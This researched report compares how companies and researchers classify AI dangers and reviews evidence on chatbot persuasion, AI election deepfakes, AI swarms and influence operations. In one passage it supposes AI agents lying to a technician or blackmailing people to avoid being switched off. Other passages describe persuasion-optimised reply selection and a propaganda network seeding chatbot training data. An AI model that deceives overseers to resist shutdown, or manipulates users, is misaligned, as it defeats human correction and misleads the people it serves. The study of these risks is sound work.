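A company can have a gap in the misinformation column and still address the subject. In February 2024, every company in the table except xAI pledged to combat deceptive AI content in that year's elections, with Google signing for DeepMind. Since then, models have become much better at breaking into computers, which gives the companies a more urgent misuse to write about. Politics may also have played a part, because a company that wants goodwill in Washington has a reason to write about cyberattacks instead of misinformation. In July 2025, the Trump administration's AI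 Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, and to diversity, equity and inclusion, from the US government's main guide to managing AI risk.

### Two broader classifications

Researchers who set out to cover the whole field have classified its dangers quite differently. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence on general-purpose AI published before December 2025. Governments set up the series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, and the writers had the final say over its content. The report isn't wholly separate from the industry, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all reviewed it.

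Bengio and colleagues sort risks by how the harm arises. Malicious use covers crime with AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions cover unreliable systems and loss of control. Systemic risks, which come from widespread use of AI, cover effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

Of the three dangers, only job displacement fits into a single category of this scheme. Misinformation is spread across three categories. A faked voice in a scam counts as criminal content, a propaganda campaign as manipulation, and a court case invented by a chatbot as a reliability failure. Existential risk has no category of its own. Loss of control, the most discussed route to it, is classed as a malfunction, while a virus built to kill everyone would come under biological weapons.

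*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), a project based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), compiles other people's lists of AI risks. The researchers searched academic databases for classifications of AI risk, asked experts for more, and followed citations in both directions. They found 43 documents, and later additions brought the total to 65, with 1,612 risks. To sort the risks, they started with the existing classification that fitted best, coded each risk as its original authors had presented it, and changed the categories when a risk didn't fit. By March 2026, according to Slattery (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, the database held 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks.

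The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* sorts risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. Misinformation is the smallest domain, with 4% of the risks in the 65-document version, and mainly covers falsehoods that AI systems produce or spread inadvertently. Deliberate disinformation falls under the malicious actors domain, in a subdomain that also includes surveillance and has 6% of the risks. Job displacement falls into two socioeconomic subdomains, one on inequality and worse employment (3%) and one on the devaluation of human effort (2%). Existential risk has no category of its own. The closest subdomains are AI that pursues its own goals (7%), AI with dangerous capabilities (4%), and cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (5%).

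Those shares add up to about 31%, even with surveillance and ordinary malware included, so more than two-thirds of the catalogued risks fall outside the three categories. The percentages show how often researchers listed a risk, not how likely or severe it is, so human extinction and a chatbot swearing at a customer can each count as one entry.

Any short list of dangers will leave out many. The average document in the MIT collection covers 8 of the 24 subdomains, and none covers them all, so which dangers a list omits matters more than how many.

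### What the three categories leave out

Cyberattacks and biological weapons are the most obvious omissions from the list of misinformation, job displacement and existential risk, because nearly every company above names them. An attack that shut down a country's hospital computers for a month would not be misinformation or job displacement, and it would not be an existential risk because the country would recover. The chatbot-assisted pandemic described earlier doesn't fit any of the three categories either.

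Concentration of power is also missing, although it appears in 41% of the documents that Slattery and colleagues collected. Amodei illustrates it with the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune came to about 2% of US economic output in the Gilded Age. The same share would now be about $600 billion, and Musk was already worth about $700 billion in January 2026, before AI had produced most of its economic effect. Amodei worries that a few people with fortunes that large could control government policy. This could happen even if everyone kept their jobs.

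Bias and privacy are missing from both the 2023 grouping and the companies' headline lists, yet researchers' frameworks cover these two subjects most often. Unfair discrimination, such as a hiring model marking down applicants with foreign names, appears in 63% of the MIT documents, and the exposure of private information appears in 59%. One innocent explanation for the omission is that these problems also affect older and simpler AI, so someone writing about the newest models may leave them to others. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage in their 2025 edition, but dropped all four in 2026 to concentrate on risks at the frontier, partly because a United Nations panel was to assess wider effects.

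Companies may also have a self-interested reason to emphasise superintelligence over bias, privacy and copyright. Those three are complaints about products already on sale, for which a company might have to pay, while warnings about superintelligence carry less legal risk. Amodei rejects one environmental complaint outright, saying that data centres' water use is not a problem.

But the companies' leaders do discuss at least one way their current products harm people without misinformation, job losses or a threat to humanity. Amodei's list of AI's indirect effects includes suicides, romantic attachment to chatbots, and "AI psychosis", a popular name for delusions that seem to develop or worsen during long conversations with a chatbot. Suleyman has a similar worry about chatbots that seem conscious. Bengio and colleagues report that AI companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small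 share of whom show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact.

### Where the categories overlap

The three categories overlap because they are different kinds of thing. Misinformation is a type of content, job displacement is an effect on workers, and existential risk is a degree of severity. Slattery and colleagues had a similar problem with the lists they collected, some of which contained causes while others contained harms, so they made two classifications. One sorts risks by subject, and the other by whether a human or an AI system causes the harm, whether it is intentional, and whether it happens before or after release.

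A single chain of events can involve job displacement, misinformation and existential risk. Amodei argues that democracy rests partly on the economy's need for ordinary people. If AI did most of the work, citizens would lose that leverage, and a small group that owned the AI might come to control the government. If the group then used AI propaganda to keep the public loyal and held power forever, job losses and disinformation would have led to an existential catastrophe.

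Other researchers group these dangers differently. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report from November, puts changes in employment, education and "social cognition" into one category, on the grounds that their effects build up slowly and current harm is limited. It puts catastrophic and existential risks in a separate category, based mainly on capability tests and expert judgement.

Pachocki expects the distinction between misuse and misalignment to blur too as AI systems act more independently, because an agent that someone has trained to do harm may go well beyond what that person wanted. He also expects some agents to pursue their own objectives by bargaining with people, tricking them or blackmailing them. An agent that lied to a technician to avoid being switched off would be spreading disinformation, but most people would call that a loss of control.

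## Can AI change what people believe?

In controlled experiments, talking with a chatbot for about ten minutes can move people's stated political views by several points on a 100-point scale, and sometimes by more than ten. Most of the change fades within months. As this evidence built up, AI companies were dropping misinformation from their lists of dangers, and OpenAI removed persuasion from its safety framework in 2025. The main uncertainty is how large the effect would be among people who aren't paid to listen.

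### How researchers measure persuasion

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for building more nuclear power stations. They ask 2,000 people to rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100, and the average is 40. Half of them, chosen at random, then talk with a chatbot instructed to argue for the power stations. The other half, the control group, talk with a chatbot about dogs. Everyone then rates the policy again. If the average rises to 52 in the first group and 42 in the control group, the persuasion effect is 10 percentage points. Without a control group, the researchers would have credited the chatbot with all 12 points, including two that came from something else, such as people thinking harder the second time.

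A 10-point shift on this scale is a change in the average rating, not the percentage of people who changed sides. If everyone moved from 20 to 30, they would all still oppose the policy. But if many people started just below the midpoint, the same shift could turn far more than 10% of them into supporters. Some researchers report the average shift and others the change in the share of supporters, so it's risky to compare numbers across studies.

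### The 2025 experiments

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, paired 900 people in the United States with an opponent for an online debate. The opponent was either another person or GPT-4, and some opponents received demographic data about the participant. Excluding ties, GPT-4 with the data was more persuasive than a human 64.4% of the time. The odds that participants would agree more with their opponent afterward were 81% higher than in debates between humans, with a plausible range of 26% to 161%. Without the data, GPT-4's lead was small enough to be due to chance, according to the preprint, *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024). The researchers measured agreement straight after the debate, so these results don't show how long the change lasted.

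Hause Lin and colleagues tested chatbots on voters before real elections. In the American experiment, 2,306 people said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris, then talked with a chatbot that supported one of them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025). They knew it would try to persuade them. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, roughly four times the effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020 (Waldron, *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, 2026). The pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters only 1.51 points. About a third of the American effect remained a month later (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

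Lin found much larger effects elsewhere. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate moved by about 10 points. According to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*, the largest shift occurred among 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on legalising psychedelics. Most Americans had probably made up their minds about Trump by 2024, while few had a settled view on psychedelics law.

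In the biggest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 adults in Britain talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by about 9 points, or about 15 if they had disagreed at the start. A 200-word message written by GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o moved people by about three points more. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

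### Newer models and expert humans

Later models have been at least as persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) describes two experiments with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In the first, a video advertisement raised the share of people who supported lower college fees for illegal immigrants by 13.5 points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. Kalla, Le and others had found no clear difference between AI and advertisements in similar tests of an older model. In the second experiment, which used only chatbots, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, and Grok 4 the smallest, at 11.8.

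Advertisements are a weak comparison, since few people watch them closely. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000. They moved people's views by 8.3 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary members of the public, but the AI models beat the debaters by 4.6 points. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This raised the debaters' score to 9.7 points, still about four short of the AI.

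The same researchers also tested whether AI could get people to give money away, since people can change a political opinion in a survey without giving anything up. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate project with 14,779 British adults, which asked people to sign real petitions with their name and email address. A conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

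These effects mostly faded. A median of ten months after people talked about politics with the AI or its human rivals, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. After four and a half months, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate. Still, the AI's remaining effect on political views after ten months is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers.

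### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Larger models are more persuasive, but how a model is trained after its initial training can matter more than its size. In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computation in initial training adds about 1.6 points to a model's persuasive effect. Two versions of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after that stage.

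Training for persuasion can also make up for a model's small size. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to predict how far each reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of the open models they tested by 2.3 points, compared with a starting effect they put at 7.3. A model small enough to run on a laptop went from about 6 points to 9, level with the older GPT-4o. So a propagandist with modest resources might not need a frontier lab's best model, or have to get past its refusals.

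People have worried about personally tailored messages since well before ChatGPT, but the evidence that tailoring makes them more persuasive is weak. Across all their methods, Hackenburg and colleagues found that personal information added only 0.4 points to an effect of 8.5. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In Salvi's study, GPT-4 reliably beat humans only when it had personal data, but this does not establish that the data made the difference, because its leads with and without the data might be nearly the same size. Hackenburg's much larger British study compared tailored and untailored chatbots directly, so its small estimate deserves more weight.

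The number of factual claims seems to matter more. When Hackenburg and colleagues instructed models to supply facts and evidence, the effect was 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they told the models only to be as persuasive as possible. In the contest with the debaters, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a human, it made about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, though the slower pace and shorter messages may also have contributed.

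Chen and colleagues found a less consistent pattern. The same instruction to supply facts raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 points to 20.3 but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. People did not change their minds more in conversations with more sources and numbers. Using more claims may therefore make some models much more persuasive, but not all.

Facts also seem to work better on opinions than on actions. In the petition experiments, the instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best of eight strategies at changing people's views but the worst at getting signatures, where it added 16.2 points. A mixture of strategies, including emotional appeals and concrete plans for action, added 23.7. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did.

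### Persuasion and accuracy

In the 2025 British experiments, an AI fact-checker, whose ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the chatbots' claims as accurate. But the methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When the newer version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive advantage they tested would move people by 15.9 points, and that nearly 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

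David Rand, a senior author on both the British study and Lin's, told Scientific American that a model under pressure to produce more claims runs out of true ones and "has to start grasping at straws". On this account, falsehoods are a side effect of making more claims and don't themselves persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues found some evidence for this when they told one model to use made-up information and it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test of whether lying persuades, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

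False claims seem to persuade people just as well as true ones. In the debaters study, people's sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate. An unscrupulous persuader therefore loses little by inventing evidence, at least within the conversation. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. That distinction is hard to maintain when someone receives 37 claims in a quarter of an hour and can't tell which are false.

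Telling chatbots to be truthful doesn't fully solve the problem. Lin and colleagues told theirs to stick to facts, yet those arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries. As Rand points out to Waldron, a chatbot can also mislead with true statements alone, by leaving out whatever favours the other side. The trade-off may not be fixed, though, since some models in the debaters study were more accurate than the humans and others far less so.

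### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. GPT-4 then responded to that evidence. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

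Follow-up studies have supported the finding. Waldron describes one in which the AI's arguments worked even when people thought they were talking with a human expert, which suggests that the arguments, rather than trust in a machine, changed their minds. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) quotes a review that found an average reduction in belief of 0.45 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's views vary, across nine trials. Such a conversation probably helps someone who believes that the moon landings were faked. But Hackenburg and colleagues cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the benefit depends on who writes the chatbot's instructions.

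### Persuasion in everyday use

Almost all of these experiments paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues studied what would happen if a company secretly instructed its chatbot to change users' minds. They built a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used for ordinary tasks. After four weeks, the researchers gave one group's chatbot hidden instructions to argue against each user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The instructions stayed in place for eight weeks. For comparison, some of the other users had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

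The open conversation shifted opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, and eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted it by 0.034. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote. On that measure, the open conversation persuaded 21 people in every 100, and the hidden campaign persuaded about one, too few to distinguish from zero.

This is partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and never mentioned it to 40% of the users in that group, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even the people who did receive the hidden arguments changed their views only about a fifth as much as those who had the open conversation, since a passing remark in a chat about household bills is much less persuasive than a sustained argument.

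Users also became slightly more likely to think the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to recommend it. Suspicion can also make a chatbot less persuasive. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that ChatGPT changed fewer minds when they first warned people of its political bias.

The field experiment is the best available evidence on covert persuasion, but it probably doesn't set an upper limit on its effects. Velez and colleagues gave the chatbot restrained instructions and did not train it for persuasion. They also tested only one issue, though they chose it because they expected people's views on it to be easy to change.

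### From a laboratory effect to votes

A large laboratory effect can shrink before election day. Suppose an election has one million voters, split evenly between candidates A and B, and B's campaign invites A's supporters to chat with an AI that argues for B. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that American campaigns are already experimenting with AI text messages of this kind.

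The example bases its laboratory effect on Rand's estimate, quoted in News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*, that about one in ten participants in Canada and Poland reported a change in voting intention. It generously assumes that they all switched to the chatbot's candidate.

| Step | Number used | Where the number comes from | Votes that switch to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of A's supporters talk with the chatbot just before voting | 1 in 10 of 500,000 | Switching rate from Canada and Poland; size of the electorate assumed | 50,000 |
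| The campaign can contact only some of them | 50% | Assumed | 25,000 |
| Few of those hold a real conversation | 5% | Assumed | 1,250 |
| The conversations happen a month before the vote | One-third of the effect remains | Lin's American follow-up; assumed to apply here | about 417 |

The number of switched votes is 500,000 × 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 417. Each switch takes a vote from A and gives one to B, so the gap between them changes by about 833 votes, or 0.08% of the total. With the American rate of one in 25 instead of one in ten, the gap changes by about 333 votes.

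The 5% is the least certain number and has a large effect on the answer. If only 1% of the people contacted hold a real conversation, B gains 83 votes. If half of them do, B gains about 4,200 and the gap changes by 0.8% of the total, which could decide a close race. A campaign would struggle to get half of its opponents to discuss politics with a machine for ten minutes. The company behind a popular chatbot already has an audience, since about half of American adults use chatbots (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). But these people mostly want help with things other than politics. Velez and colleagues quote Anthropic's finding that only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, concerned elections or voting.

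The effect on the vote also depends on when the conversations happen. Nearly all of the 1,250 switches might last if the conversations happened the day before the vote, but fewer than 200 would if they happened ten months earlier and the effect faded as it did in the debaters study.

The example leaves out A's campaign, which could run its own chatbot and cancel much of the gain. It also leaves out turnout. The petition experiments had most of their effect on people who already agreed with the cause, so B's campaign might gain more by using the chatbot to urge B's supporters to vote, without changing anyone's beliefs. However, voting takes more effort than signing a petition online.

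## Has AI-generated misinformation done measurable harm?

AI-generated falsehoods have cost people money and fooled editors, and people have used AI to put others' faces into fake sexual images. Nobody has shown that AI-generated falsehoods changed the result of an election, and researchers have rarely measured whether they change beliefs outside experiments. Public debate often fails to distinguish how much false content people produce, how many others see it, and how many of those change their minds. Most of the numbers cover only production, such as counts of deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of events that never happened).

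### The 2024 elections

Nearly half the world's population could vote in 2023 and 2024, so those years were an early test of the fear that deepfakes would swing elections. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined every case in *WIRED* magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They judged whether each maker meant to deceive, then estimated what similar content would have cost without AI.

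Kapoor and Narayanan found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases of AI use in elections that they examined. A Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a cloned voice to speak to voters, and journalists in Venezuela presented the news through AI avatars to avoid government reprisals. They estimated that a video editor, voice actor or Photoshop expert could have made the content in the other 39 cases for a few hundred dollars at most.

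The best-known deception was a recorded phone call in January 2024 that imitated President Joe Biden and told people not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The street magician who made the recording said it took him 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*. American regulators fined the man behind the call $6 million. As Kapoor and Narayanan point out, a human impersonator could have made the recording about as easily, and it worked only on people who believed the president was phoning to ask them not to vote.

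Cruder fakes were much more common. In one, someone cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a collection of misinformation about the US election in which such "cheap fakes" outnumbered AI-generated content seven to one. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive two of the biggest false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

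The 78 cases are better evidence of what people did with AI in 2024 than of what AI makes possible. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many cases, and no database can include a fake that nobody recognised. They also compare costs only for single items. Without AI, one video costs only a few hundred dollars, but a thousand different videos would cost a propagandist hundreds of thousands.

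### The 2026 midterms

Two years later, AI was a normal part of American campaign advertising. In May, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political ads, reported in *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026) that at least $19.7 million had been spent on ads made or enhanced with AI. By September, it had found at least 164 such ads, costing just under $80 million, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). In October, the count reached 220 ads and more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 campaign, according to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026).

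These totals are probably too low, since the project found the ads through news reports, disclaimers and its own monitoring for AI imagery, and would have missed convincing fakes. They also don't measure deception, because an honest ad with an AI-enhanced background can count. They are a better rough guide to reach, since campaigns pay to put ads in front of voters.

James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas, was one of the most deepfaked candidates. PolitiFact describes six AI videos mocking him that the group Citizens for Sanity posted within several days. In one, a lifelike Talarico proclaims that Jesus was "a radical feminist" while a woman hurries three children past him. Talarico won. Most of the AI ads that the Wesleyan researchers had found by September favoured Republicans, but the party lost heavily at every level, as Javaid (2026) reports in *AI-generated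 political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*.

Ireland had a similar case in October 2025, when a fake news bulletin showed the presidential candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won days later with about 63% of the vote.

These results count against the idea that AI fakes can decide an election on their own. They don't support the stronger claim in Javaid's headline, because Talarico and Connolly might have won by more without the fakes.

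### Supply, demand and distribution

*Misinformation reloaded* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023), published before any of these votes, predicted that generative AI would have at most a modest effect on misinformation. A false story can influence people only if they see it, and their attention is limited. The internet already contained a huge number of falsehoods, but the average user saw very few of them because a small minority did most of the reading and sharing. Those people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, and they go looking for such material. Someone who already spends an hour a day reading that vaccines are poison will not spend more time on it just because AI has produced more articles.

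Simon, Altay and Mercier thought more realistic fakes would make little difference, since committed believers accept crude ones and most other people get their news from a few mainstream outlets. Reliable publishers can also use AI to make their work more appealing. People see far more reliable content than false content, so AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it raised the appeal of reliable news for misinformation to gain more from AI overall.

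In a later paper, *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), Simon and Altay add evidence from real campaigns. One review of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising have, on average, no effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections. In another study, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads over eight months, with minimal effect. These results deserve a lot of weight because people saw the messages in ordinary life. But they come from conventional campaigning, and in experiments, conversations with chatbots change more minds than ads do.

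The argument is weakest where people ask AI for information themselves, because a voter who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already giving it the attention a propagandist normally has to win. Simon and Altay cite an international survey in which only 7% of people used generative AI for news and politics. That figure now looks dated, at least for the United States. Xinhua reports a 2026 survey in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to research a race, and about two in five had already got election details from an AI search summary. Simon, Altay and Mercier acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from rich democracies with many competing news outlets, so AI might do more damage elsewhere.

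*Generative Propaganda* (2025) offers another explanation for why deceptive deepfakes are rare. Influencers, political consultants and other creators tended to make their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote someone, because covertly attacking people with AI carried legal risks and could ruin the creators' reputations. If so, this restraint could disappear as campaigns get used to deepfakes, even if the technology stops improving. The videos of Talarico suggest that this may have started in the United States.

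### Targeting, fake crowds and doubt

AI lets a propagandist write a different message for every reader at almost no cost. But the experiments in the previous section found that tailored messages are barely more persuasive than generic ones, so tailoring is a weak reply to Simon, Altay and Mercier. Producing many versions of a message may help more with distribution than with persuasion. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook data engineer quoted by Xinhua, points out that people who spread disinformation can keep tweaking a post until some version gets past the moderators.

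A more serious reply involves fake people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) discuss them in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in January 2026. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms.

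An opponent of a planned town bypass could run 60 such agents in local Facebook groups. After months of chat about football and school dinners, one agent would complain about the noise, another would ask about the cost, and a third would claim that everyone on its street is against the bypass. Even if none of these posts is especially persuasive, residents may turn against the bypass because most of their neighbours seem to oppose it. Schroeder and colleagues call this effect "synthetic consensus". A swarm could get around the limits on attention because it reaches people where they already spend time and doesn't need them to read an extra article.

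This danger is plausible but so far undocumented. Schroeder and colleagues describe the harms as conditional, and nobody seems to have shown a swarm with all five features changing opinion in a real community. Their main historical example is the campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016, before generative AI. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues take this as a sign of how much the need for human labour limited such campaigns, a limit that AI could remove. But the result fits the demand argument equally well, since the content may have reached few people because few wanted it.

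Propagandists may also be trying to influence what chatbots say. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. If this works, chatbots could repeat the network's claims to people who would never visit its sites.

Convincing fakes can also make people doubt real evidence. The "liar's dividend" is the benefit a politician gets from dismissing a genuine recording as fake. Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that there is some limited evidence for it, but argue that it doesn't depend on AI. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before ChatGPT existed. Whether such denials work probably depends on how much people already trust the politician.

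Simon and Altay argue that people aren't gullible, citing an analysis of studies with more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries. It found that people are good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That scepticism also suggests that extra doubt could do more damage than extra falsehoods.

AI chatbots are a poor way to check whether media is real. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes tests that the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, ran between February and August 2026. Most popular chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Even a perfect detector of AI-generated media would miss real footage presented misleadingly. In 2024, according to Verdict, a video spread of the British MP Rachael Maskell supporting migration. It looked AI-generated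 because her lips didn't match her words, but it was a real speech from 2015 that people were passing off as recent.

### What companies have found

OpenAI regularly reports on influence operations that used ChatGPT. It rates them from one to six on the Breakout Scale, devised at the Brookings Institution, a Washington research group. The scale measures how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts, not how many people it convinces. None of the five operations OpenAI disclosed in May 2024 scored above two, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In June 2026 OpenAI gave the lowest rating to a Chinese campaign against American data centres, as PC Gamer reports in *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation*.

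A Russian campaign that OpenAI exposed in August 2026 was more elaborate. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operators promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel that ranked countries by "sovereignty" and flattered Russia. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copies of other people's work. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts about the institute's website. Few people saw those posts, but most of the operators' Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of category three.

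In October 2026 OpenAI described another Russian operation and rated it a five, the highest rating OpenAI had given so far, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating was largely due to a hoax in Peru. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and tricked some schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet confirmed that one school had held such an event. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) explains that a Polish report about the event then led a far-right member of the European Parliament to propose an entry ban on Bandera's supporters.

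This is the widest-reaching operation OpenAI has found, but AI had a small part in it. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for events they hadn't caused. They also used it for forged leaks and scripts for audio recordings, and some of their false claims spread widely enough to draw official denials (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). OpenAI thought the operation closely resembled those "of the pre-AI age", except that AI made some of the work easier.

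AI mattered more to an Iranian operation in the same disclosure. Its members invented seven journalists, used ChatGPT to polish their articles and pitches, and placed nearly 100 articles, mostly about the conflict between the United States and Iran, in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago such a group would have found it much harder to write convincingly enough for legitimate outlets. The operators also generated social media comments in bulk, but hardly anyone read them.

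In 2024 Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, said that AI doesn't solve the problem of distribution (KQED, *OpenAI thwarts influence operations by Russia, China and Israel*). The comments support him, but better writing got the articles past editors, whose outlets then distributed them. So quality can matter more than Simon, Altay and Mercier expected, at least when a fake has to get past an editor.

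| Case | What people produced | Who saw it | Measured change in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet Research Agency on Twitter, 2016, without generative AI | Posts from fake accounts | 1% of users saw 70% of the content | None detected |
| AI ads in the US midterms, 2026 | At least 220 ads | Audience unknown; over $137 million of spending | Not isolated |
| International Burke Institute, 2026 | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000 to 20,000 followers | Not measured |
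| Russian operation in Latin America, 2026 | Forged documents, audio scripts, a hoax on schools | Enough people to draw official denials and a politician's response | Not measured |
| Iranian fake journalists, 2026 | Nearly 100 articles, plus comments in bulk | Readers of about a dozen outlets; few for the comments | Not measured |

Only one case in the table includes a measurement of whether opinion changed, and it predates generative AI. OpenAI's cases are also not a fair sample. The company can see only what people do with its own models, so it would miss a propagandist who ran an open model on a private computer. It also chooses which cases to publish, and reports that it caught foreign spies bring it good publicity.

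### Errors by AI assistants

AI assistants also mislead people when nobody intends it. An error can reach thousands of people without spreading from person to person if they all put the same question to the same assistant. Simon, Altay and Mercier set unintended errors aside in 2023 because models were improving and they saw no clear way for an honest user's mistake to spread.

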